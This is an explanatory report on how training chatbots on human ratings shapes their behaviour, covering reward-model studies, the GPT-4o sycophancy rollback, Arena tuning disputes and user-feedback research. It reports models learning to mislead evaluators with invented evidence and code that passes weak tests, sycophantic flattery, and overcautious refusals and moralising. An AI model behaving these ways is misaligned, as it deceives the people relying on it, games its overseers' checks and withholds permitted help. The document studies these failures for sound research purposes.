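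To correct the reward models, the researchers trained them on extra pairs of answers in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, and their scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. But disagreement rose by about 4 points for sycophancy and 5 for structure, features the models had not originally preferred more than people did. Developers therefore need to check whether a reward model has a bias before they correct it.

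Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the models that judge answers. They did not train a chatbot with those models, so their results show only what a chatbot trained that way would have an incentive to do. Some of the edited answers are also cruder than anything a good chatbot would write. One, for example, congratulated the user on an "insightful question" about exercise.

### Answers that persuade without being right

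Training on ratings may also make a chatbot better at convincing raters that its wrong answers are right, which is worse than padding or flattery because it is harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect. The researchers trained two models of 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 to answer questions about long stories and DeepSeek-Coder to solve programming problems. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare what people believed with the truth.

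For the questions about stories, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on Arena votes and another with one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

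They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per problem and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
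|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 | 41%, 48% | 47%, 70% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 43%, 59% | 41%, 65% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31%, 46% | 30%, 48% |

People approved of more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Its wrong answers to these questions became much more convincing.

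The evaluators' comments help explain why. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The programs had become harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which incorrect programs now often passed. The students spent slightly longer on the new programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so their mistakes weren't due to a lack of effort. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of high ratings, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

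The experiment on stories has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never received the story, so it could only score whether an argument sounded good. The chatbot received only the first few hundred tokens of texts that averaged about 5,000, and in roughly 87% of cases that excerpt did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna's team repeated the training, their model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

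They then repeated the Arena-vote version with the full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt that let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories made a big difference, but the other changes also mattered.

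In a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, members of the original team defended both choices. They noted that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that real raters don't have time to check a long article either. The second point is reasonable, since raters often judge answers they can't check. But a developer would normally give the chatbot the text it has to answer questions about. A chatbot that can't find the right answer can improve only its argument, so this experiment probably exaggerates what happens in ordinary training.

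The critique does not refute all of the original findings. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with people, so their more accurate model may also have made more convincing mistakes. They looked only briefly at the programming task. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger one, although its reward came from automatic tests that imitated people's habits rather than from people's ratings.

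As the newer model in the repeat experiment shows, results from small, old models may not apply to current ones. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on human preferences made their smaller models worse at a wide range of standard tests but made their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better at many of them. They warned that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusions. A more capable chatbot can more easily earn a good rating by being right, which should reduce the problem when raters can recognise a right answer. When they can't, the chatbot's greater ability might just make its mistakes more persuasive.

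### Indifference to the truth

A chatbot can mislead people without stating anything false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for statements made without regard for their truth, and divides them into four kinds. The examples in this table, about the two-page cover letter, are invented.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fine words with little content | "Your letter tells a powerful story of growth." |
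| Paltering | True statements chosen to mislead | "Some people have been hired after sending long letters." |
| Weasel words | Vague wording that avoids commitment | "Many would say that detail can be an advantage." |
| Unverified claims | Confident statements without support | "Recruiters read longer letters more carefully." |

If a chatbot learns to say whatever raters like, it could plausibly learn both to evade questions with weasel words and to make the unverified claims typical of blunt replies.

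The study measured how indifferent models were to the truth with a score it calls the Bullshit Index. It used two existing sets of test questions and a new one with 2,400 scenarios for 100 AI assistants. RLHF made the problem significantly worse. Asking models to reason step by step also increased some forms of bullshit, particularly empty rhetoric and paltering. Weasel words were the most common form in answers about politics. Chatbots may have learned this for reasons besides ratings, since developers often want their products to stay neutral.

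The finding about RLHF is more recent than the disputed experiment with stories and doesn't depend on it. Preference training can make other faults worse, even though Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that some sycophancy predates it.

### Rating an answer after seeing its consequences

Real consequences can take weeks to appear, so *RLHS* simulates them before collecting a rating. Evaluators rate the advice after seeing a plausible account of what happened once the user received it, and the chatbot learns from these ratings.

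Suppose the applicant with the long cover letter would give praise 8 out of 10 on the spot and the advice to cut a page only 6. A chatbot trained on these ratings would learn to praise the letter. Suppose also that he has a 10% chance of an interview if he sends the letter as it is and a 30% chance if he cuts it, and that once he knows the result, he gives any advice 9 if he got the interview and 3 if he didn't. The average rating for praise is now

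0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6

and for the advice to cut a page it is

0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.8

The more useful advice now gets the higher rating, although the applicant's tastes haven't changed. These numbers are invented, but they show why the timing of a rating can matter as much as who gives it.

*RLHS* tested the idea on three tasks in which a chatbot acts as a consultant, and in experiments with people. Compared with standard RLHF, which relied on immediate ratings, training on the later ratings significantly improved how well the advice served users, and their satisfaction remained high. Some evidence also suggested that the benefit carried over from one task to another.

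This experiment tests the gap between ratings and needs more directly than the others, because it still trains the chatbot on ratings but changes what evaluators know when they give them. The result suggests that part of the gap comes from asking for ratings too early, and that developers don't have to choose between useful advice and satisfied users. A rating given with hindsight is also closer to what the user would approve of on reflection.

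The method depends on the simulation being roughly right. In the cover-letter example, both kinds of advice get the same rating for the same result, so training always favors the one with the better simulated chance of an interview. If the simulator wrongly gave the long letter a 40% chance, the chatbot would learn to recommend sending it, and the evaluators would be unable to notice the mistake. The consultancy tasks were also fairly simple. *RLHS* acknowledges that a single simulated outcome may not be enough when consequences unfold in stages over a long time, as they would for someone using a chatbot to choose a career.

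## Released chatbots tuned to ratings

Experiments can show that training on ratings may produce flattery or padding, but not how often this happens in products people use. Company reports give some idea, but they are harder to interpret because a new release usually changes several things at once, and companies rarely publish tests that separate the effects. So we can often tell that a chatbot became more flattering or long-winded, but not which part of its training was responsible.

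### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI prepares such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. During reinforcement learning, it scores answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory (information saved from earlier chats) and added more recent data.

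Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes could combine in this way. Suppose the main signal gives 7 to honest advice about the two-page cover letter and 5 to praise for it, while two new signals each give 5 to the advice and 9 to the praise. If a developer adds one new signal and counts it as 20% of the total, the advice still scores higher, 6.6 to 5.8. If the developer adds both, at 20% each, the praise scores higher, 6.6 to 6.2, a problem that testing the signals one at a time would not have revealed.

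OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, and the automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model while the company tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discourages it. But the release process did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

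The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model to get thumbs-up clicks and then used thumbs-up clicks to help judge whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to flatter people could do well on this test by flattering them.

The testers' doubts were also hard to act on. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, points out that new models often behave oddly, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong, and that relying on such impressions feels risky.

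OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

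OpenAI promised to let problems such as sycophancy and hallucination block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new models early. OpenAI later said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment.

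Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than a quick click, but a satisfied user hasn't necessarily benefited. For example, someone could happily use a flattering chatbot for years without learning that their cover letters are too long.

The Wall Street Journal, quoted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on this data showed little improvement on the company's tests of science and reasoning. So people may have liked the model more even though it wasn't much more capable, although those tests leave out a lot that could make an answer more useful.

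### The Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, a different version was competing in Arena under the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and some users noticed that the two behaved differently. Arena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, promised to rank the public version too, and said it would update its rules.

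Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the prompts from the published comparisons, then compared its answers with the Arena version's trait by trait. The difference in length had a strength of 0.97 out of a possible 1, which means the Arena version gave the longer answer at least 97% of the time. It was also more enthusiastic (0.95) and used more bold and italic text (0.96).

Arena voters had shown only a mild preference for longer answers (0.16). If Meta trained the model on similar votes, the training amplified that preference until the model gave longer answers almost every time. Singhal and colleagues saw a similar exaggeration when they trained reward models on people's choices.

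Some users would have been worse off with these changes. The Arena version was less concise (−0.75) and somewhat less likely to follow the requested format (−0.14). But it differed little in how often it avoided questions (−0.07) or admitted uncertainty (−0.03), so the tuning seems to have added padding and enthusiasm more than evasion.

In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells human rating work to AI developers, someone asked the Arena version what time it was. It replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but did not answer the question. A chatbot without access to a clock can't know the time, but it can say so in one sentence.

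This comparison shows more clearly than the GPT-4o case how the model's behaviour changed, because both versions answered the same prompts. It doesn't show what Meta did to produce the change. But anyone who chose Maverick for its ranking got a model that behaved quite differently from the one people had voted for.

### The dispute over testing in Arena

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that Arena's rules favoured large companies. A company could test many versions of a model privately and then publish only the best score. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking.

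*The Leaderboard Illusion* used a simulation to estimate the advantage of choosing the best of several versions, but it gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

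The researchers also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of a real difference. But a developer that published only the higher score would still have benefited from luck.

Luck is only part of the problem. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what the margins in Cohere's test imply. On average, the highest score will be about 15 points too high, and new votes will gradually correct it. But if the versions really differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the most popular one will on average be about 15 points more popular than a typical version, and its lead will last as new votes come in.

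Arena argues that any lasting gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, and that helping developers find their best version is good. That is true if voters prefer the more useful version. But if they prefer the one with more bold text and enthusiasm, testing many versions will help a company find that one instead. New votes are unlikely to fix this, because the new voters will probably have the same tastes.

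The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private tests by academic labs and suggested that only some developers knew they could run them. Arena said its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025. It agreed to state the policy more explicitly. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena also planned to label the released model's score provisional until the model received another 2,000 votes. The extra votes would help correct a score inflated by luck, but a company could still choose the version that best suits voters' tastes.

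Companies can also train on conversations from Arena. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this benchmark has only 500 prompts and is scored by an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about real votes. The objection is reasonable, although the researchers report that scores on the benchmark closely follow those in Arena. They also found that the extra data brought limited benefits on other tasks, so a model can get much better at the kind of test Arena uses without becoming much better in general.

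Arena's adjustments for style and sentiment, and its later corrections for biased voting, should make some of these tactics less effective, but they can only remove the effect of preferences that Arena measures.

Surge AI goes further and argues that Arena's votes are too careless to be worth correcting. It examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

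The cake pan is a good example of a confident error that beat a correct answer, but the 52% figure is harder to interpret. If every judgement had been between two answers, voters choosing at random would have disagreed with Surge about half the time. Arena votes as a whole are not that random, since newer models consistently beat older ones. Surge's sample may have been unusual, or it may have counted ties as disagreements. Many of the disagreements could also have been about taste. Even OpenAI's trained raters disagreed with one another about 27% of the time.

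Surge also has a commercial interest in the question, because developers who stop trusting free public votes may pay for its services. Hosking and colleagues found that paid raters miss many errors too.

### The complaints about GPT-5

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) cites OpenAI's own measurements, in which the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. But many users complained that the new model gave shorter, less engaging answers, even to simple questions, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025).

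Some people probably missed the flattery, but users also complained that GPT-5 was slower and had tighter limits on how many prompts they could send. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system for choosing between GPT-5's faster and more thorough modes had broken for part of a day, which made the model seem "way dumber".

Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* adds that critics found GPT-5 less helpful with simple tasks and too cautious. So some people may have been complaining about worse help and others about a colder tone. Online complaints don't show how many people objected to each, or how many preferred GPT-5 and said nothing.

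The day after GPT-5's launch, Altman said that subscribers to OpenAI's Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o. A week later the company made GPT-5 warmer because, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, users had found it too formal. The new version would use phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start". In a post quoted in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI to rollout a friendlier ChatGPT-5 personality with subtle phrases*, Altman wrote that the real solution was to let users customise the chatbot's style.

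The GPT-4o and GPT-5 episodes show how hard it is to set a single tone for everyone. In April, OpenAI had to withdraw a model that its test users liked. In August, it released a model that flattered people less, then had to make it friendlier. GPT-4o remained available to some ChatGPT users until February 2026.

### OpenAI's later changes of tone

OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone over the following year. The table, based mainly on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, lists the main changes it announced.

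| Date | Model | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer and friendlier |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer by default, with more personality settings |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured, with the most important information first |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer needless refusals, caveats and moralising introductions |
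| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused answers, and corrections when agreement wouldn't help |

At first OpenAI mostly made the chatbot warmer, explaining in *GPT‑5.1* (2025) that users wanted AI to be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. From February 2026 it focused more on removing things people found annoying, including some forms of warmth. It said GPT-5.2 Instant could come across as "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings.

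The March update dealt most directly with evasive replies. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) said users had found the previous model preachy and too ready to refuse safe questions. In one example, a user asks for help calculating an arrow's path over a very long distance. The old model says it can't help anyone hit a real target, lists several safe alternatives and only then gives the basic equations. The new one says it can help, asks about the bow and the distance, and works through an example.

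Another example shows less progress. A user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The old model's reply begins, "you're not broken, and it's not just you", which OpenAI calls unnecessary and unhelpful. The new model's reply omits that line but still includes reassurance that the user might not be the problem and a claim that dating there is harder for "high-quality people". OpenAI chose this reply to illustrate the new model's improved style, but it is longer than the old one, with nine numbered reasons instead of six, and arguably just as flattering.

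Two of the new model's sample replies also end with offers that begin "If you want". Two weeks later, OpenAI said it was cutting back on that phrase, among others. Such offers can be useful when they are relevant, but they also encourage people to keep chatting.

A chatbot can become more direct without becoming less accurate. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant hallucinated 26.8% less than earlier models on questions about subjects such as medicine and law when it could search the web, and 19.7% less when it could not. On conversations in which users had reported a factual error, it hallucinated 22.5% less with web access and 9.6% less without it. Using such reports is more promising than rewarding every thumbs-up, because the user points to a specific fault that the company can check.

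In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the updated model's answers to financial, medical and legal questions were 68% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI also changed the model's style in the same update. The result shows that a developer can improve style and accuracy together, but not that a more direct style makes answers more accurate.

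### Personality settings and the goblins

Settings are a sensible way to serve people who want different things. By November 2025, ChatGPT users could choose from personalities that included Friendly, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical, and could adjust how warm and concise its answers were and how often it used emojis (MacRumors, *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1*, 2025). Someone who wants short answers no longer has to accept the style that the average user prefers.

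But training a chatbot for one setting can affect the others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar with them, so OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain it. It found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. It later found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

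To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward used to train the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. During training, the words became more common in Nerdy answers, and they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI had also used some of the model's own answers as training examples, which probably made the habit stronger.

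OpenAI removed the reward and retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which also mentioned goblins too often. The company therefore had to add instructions to Codex, its coding tool, to discourage such mentions.

The goblins did little harm, but of these cases, this one gives the best evidence of how a reward changed a released chatbot. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems and traced the habit to one reward, which it did not do in its account of the GPT-4o update. The reward was for a playful style that OpenAI had chosen, not for users' ratings. Still, if a habit of mentioning goblins can spread from one personality to the others, flattery learned for a friendly personality might spread too. Flattery would also be harder to notice, because a company can't find it by searching for a single word.

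Some side effects are easier to catch. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automatic monitoring had detected more content flags.

### How similar chatbots have become

People who dislike one chatbot's manner may not find the others very different. Krishna and colleagues compared the personalities of nine models from nine developers. They told each model to pick one of two traits, such as "structured" or "poetic", and adopt it in its answer without naming it. Another AI model then guessed the trait from the answer. After more than 10,000 such tests per model, the researchers ranked 144 traits by how strongly each model favoured them.

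The nine models ranked the traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.76 between pairs of models, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. All nine tended to choose traits such as "structured" and "methodical", and ranked "sycophantic" among their 15 least favoured. They differed most on traits such as "poetic" and "playful".

A low ranking for "sycophantic" is only mildly reassuring, because few models would choose such an unflattering word over the alternatives, and a model that avoids the label may still praise a bad cover letter. The researchers tested each model only once, in early 2026, so their results show that the models were similar but not whether they had become more similar.

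Findeis and colleagues found some evidence of change over time when they gave 500 Arena prompts to successive versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini released over about a year. The three families became more alike in how much they complimented the user, but they still differed in their use of bold and italic text. ChatGPT's personality changed more from version to version than Claude's or Gemini's, which fits its repeated changes of tone.

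Ratings are only one possible reason for the similarity. Krishna and colleagues point out that developers train on much of the same text, hire raters from overlapping groups and face similar safety requirements. Developers also use different methods to shape behaviour. For example, OpenAI combines its Model Spec with user feedback, while Anthropic has used the written principles of Constitutional AI.

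On the same test, the correlation between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 was 0.83, so these two models were more alike than an average pair from different companies. But "poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th, while "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. Two models can therefore be similar overall and still differ in the traits that matter most to a particular user. Someone who used ChatGPT to plan a project might have welcomed the change, while someone who used it to write poems could reasonably feel that OpenAI had replaced it with a different chatbot.

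## What users say they want and how they react: surveys and conversation logs

Researchers can learn what people want from a chatbot without having them choose between two answers. They can ask people to describe a good chatbot in their own words, or look at what users do after reading an answer, such as complaining, asking again or leaving. Both methods reveal wishes that people can't express by picking an answer. But people don't always favor the kind of answer they say they want, and their reactions are often hard to interpret.

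### What people ask for

Before PRISM's 1,500 annotators, from 75 countries, rated any answers, they each wrote a few sentences (40 words on average) telling an imaginary chatbot how to behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) recorded which values each person mentioned.

| Request | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Be truthful | 49% |
| Be friendly, kind or caring | 23% |
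| Be useful | 22% |
| Be polite | 22% |
| Protect people from harm | 21% |
| Be easy to understand | 19% |
| Think carefully, and admit doubt | 18% |
| Don't be biased or try to influence users | 18% |
| Adapt to the user or the situation | 12% |

These figures are approximate, because a second researcher who sorted a tenth of the responses agreed only moderately with the first (κ = 0.49). People also answered with what came to mind first and may have left out things they take for granted, which could explain why only six asked for a capable or intelligent chatbot.

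Truthfulness was by far the most common request, but people meant different things by it. Most used words such as "factual" or "accurate" without explaining them. Among those who said more, some wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought chatbots were suppressing. These wishes can conflict. One PRISM participant asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. No single answer would satisfy both this person and someone who wanted the expert consensus.

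People disagreed more openly about warmth. Of the 229 who mentioned how human a chatbot should seem, 57% wanted it to be more human and 33% wanted the opposite. One asked for as much affection as possible, and another wanted the chatbot to "validate why I may feel certain ways". Others asked it to keep its distance or found the idea "very creepy". The same reassuring reply could please one user and annoy another. Of those who mentioned safety rules, 65% were in favour and 23% were against.

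Many people attached conditions to what they wanted, such as no abusive language "unless expressly requested". A choice between two answers can't record a condition like this. A reward model could learn it only from comparisons in which some users had asked for such language and others had not.

### Do people reward what they ask for?

Many people asked the chatbot to say when it was unsure, yet the votes in PRISM showed almost no preference for answers that admitted uncertainty (a strength of −0.01, according to Findeis and colleagues). These findings could both hold if people want a chatbot to admit doubt only when it doesn't know the answer, since a rater who can't check the facts can't tell whether it knows.

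Users may also fail to notice when a chatbot gets things wrong. In 50 PRISM conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny and the models date from 2023, but the findings show how people who sincerely want the truth can still choose inaccurate answers.

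In 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited the same annotators back for *PRISM-X* (2026), and 530 took part. The share who used chatbots every day had risen from 5% to 32%, but 92% agreed that their instructions from 2023 still described what they wanted. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, and 47% made edits, mostly small ones. Even so, these general wishes look more stable than the ratings of individual replies that Ghafouri and colleagues examined.

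The participants then talked to four chatbots based on Llama models, without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary version. Kirk and colleagues had trained the second on everyone's PRISM choices, and the third to adapt to each person's own choices as well. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the user. For some participants, the description contained only facts such as age and job, while for others it also summarised their stated wishes and past ratings.

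On a 100-point scale, participants rated the individually trained chatbot 5.8 points above the ordinary one and the chatbot trained on everyone's choices 4.3 points above it. Adapting the training to each person thus added only about 1.5 points, a surprisingly small gain for people who want such different things. The small model and limited data may partly explain this, since PRISM contains only about 46 ratings per person. The chatbot given a written description of its user scored 3.6 points below the ordinary one, largely because its replies were shorter.

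Training on people's choices also made the chatbots more sycophantic, by 0.5 points on a 10-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.6 points, as scored by an AI model. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of either trait, even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. Being specific and concrete raised a reply's rating more than flattery did, so the ratings also contained useful information. But training on these annotators' choices increased flattery even though half of their original group had asked for truthfulness.

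### Testing a chatbot on your own work

Some people test a new model on their own tasks and judge it by feel, which is called vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical people who used AI every day. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had found one that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted their way of working.

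The survey can't show how common the habit is among ordinary users. But unlike most paid annotators, someone who tests a chatbot on real work can often check whether its answer worked.

The researchers also studied 40 public comparisons of models, from sources such as blogs, Reddit threads and YouTube reviews, and found that testers differed in both their prompts and their standards. To see whether this mattered, they had AI models rewrite coding problems for four imaginary users and then judge the answers from each user's point of view. For example, when the judge took a beginner's point of view, one OpenAI model beat another in 3% of comparisons with the original prompts and 77% with prompts rewritten for the beginner. It won 6% with prompts rewritten without the user in mind.

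This suggests that the best model depends on who is asking and how, but no real beginner judged those answers. AI models are poor at imitating particular people. When Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o a participant's profile and conversations, it identified that person's favourite of the four chatbots only 40% of the time, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. People's own ratings and rankings of the four conversations agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, so there was room for GPT-4o to do better.

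### Turning reactions into labels

Few users click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied about 36,000 turns between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. The developers rated only 0.6% of turns. An AI model that classified the tone of their next message detected a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, mostly negative. Its labels matched people's judgements 75% of the time.

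Conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten turns, while positive ones averaged six and neutral ones four. Long conversations give people more chances to get annoyed, but a company that treated length as a sign of satisfaction would still count many frustrated users as happy. Developers whose messages were more negative were less likely to return in the following weeks, though the correlation was only 0.15.

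For *UXBench* (2026), Hong, Zeng and colleagues built a benchmark from more than 70,000 exchanges between users and a popular Chinese AI assistant. Most of the researchers worked at Tencent, and the users had agreed to share their conversations. The team looked for six signs of dissatisfaction in a sample of 40,000 sessions.

| Sign | What the researchers looked for | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The user sent nearly the same request again | 10,337 |
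| Rephrase | The user put the request in slightly different words | 4,773 |
| Skim | The user wrote again too quickly to have read the answer properly | 756 |
| Complain | The message contained a typical phrase of complaint | 199 |
| Dismiss | The message contained a typical phrase of dismissal | 187 |
| Dislike | The user clicked the dislike button | 65 |

Dislike clicks occurred in 0.16% of sessions and made up 0.4% of all the signs. The other signs are far more common but less certain. Users counted as skimming if they sent their next message within 0.15 seconds per character of the answer, up to a limit of 30 seconds. For a 100-character answer, that means within 15 seconds. A satisfied user who found the answer in the first line and moved on could be counted as skimming, and someone who asked for one translation after another could appear to be repeating a request. The researchers had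 an AI model check the cases their rules found, which should have removed some of these mistakes.

They then used AI models to select clear, serious and representative cases, and people checked the results. The final benchmark has 7,400 cases: 1,000 answers that users liked, 1,000 that they didn't, 4,900 requests whose original answer the user disliked, and 500 complaints.

Even experienced people found it hard to tell how users had reacted. Three customer-service workers judged sets of 50 answers that users had liked or disliked, and matched the users' reactions between 66% and 74% of the time. An outside annotator can therefore misjudge an answer even when they can read the whole conversation.

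### What users disliked

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to describe the main fault in each of the 1,000 disliked answers, then grouped its descriptions. Verbosity was the most common fault (34%), followed by unfinished tasks (25%), misunderstanding the user (12%) and factual errors (11%).

Arena voters, by contrast, mildly prefer longer answers, perhaps because they can vote without reading to the end. But the disliked answers were only 12% longer than the liked ones, averaging 836 characters against 748. Claude also looked for faults only in the disliked answers, so we don't know how many of the liked ones were wordy too. For 29% of the liked answers, it named depth of knowledge or comprehensive detail as the main strength. Users may therefore object more to padding than to length itself.

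Refusals and safety problems accounted for only 0.9% of the failures. This figure probably understates how often refusals annoy people, because the researchers had removed conversations with sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content, where chatbots are most likely to refuse.

### Can AI models tell when users are dissatisfied?

Hong and colleagues asked 26 AI models to predict whether users had liked or disliked the 2,000 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate overall, at 75%. It identified 89% of the liked answers but only 61.5% of the disliked ones. GPT-5.2 identified slightly more of the disliked answers (65%), while DeepSeek V3 identified just 12%. All the models predicted "liked" too often, so a developer who relied on one to judge answers would miss a lot of dissatisfaction.

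The researchers then trained their own reward model on about 17,000 other liked and disliked answers. It did better, correctly identifying 72% of the disliked answers and 82% of the liked ones. They used it to score new answers to the 4,900 requests that had gone badly the first time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave answers that the reward model rated satisfactory for 57.1% of these requests.

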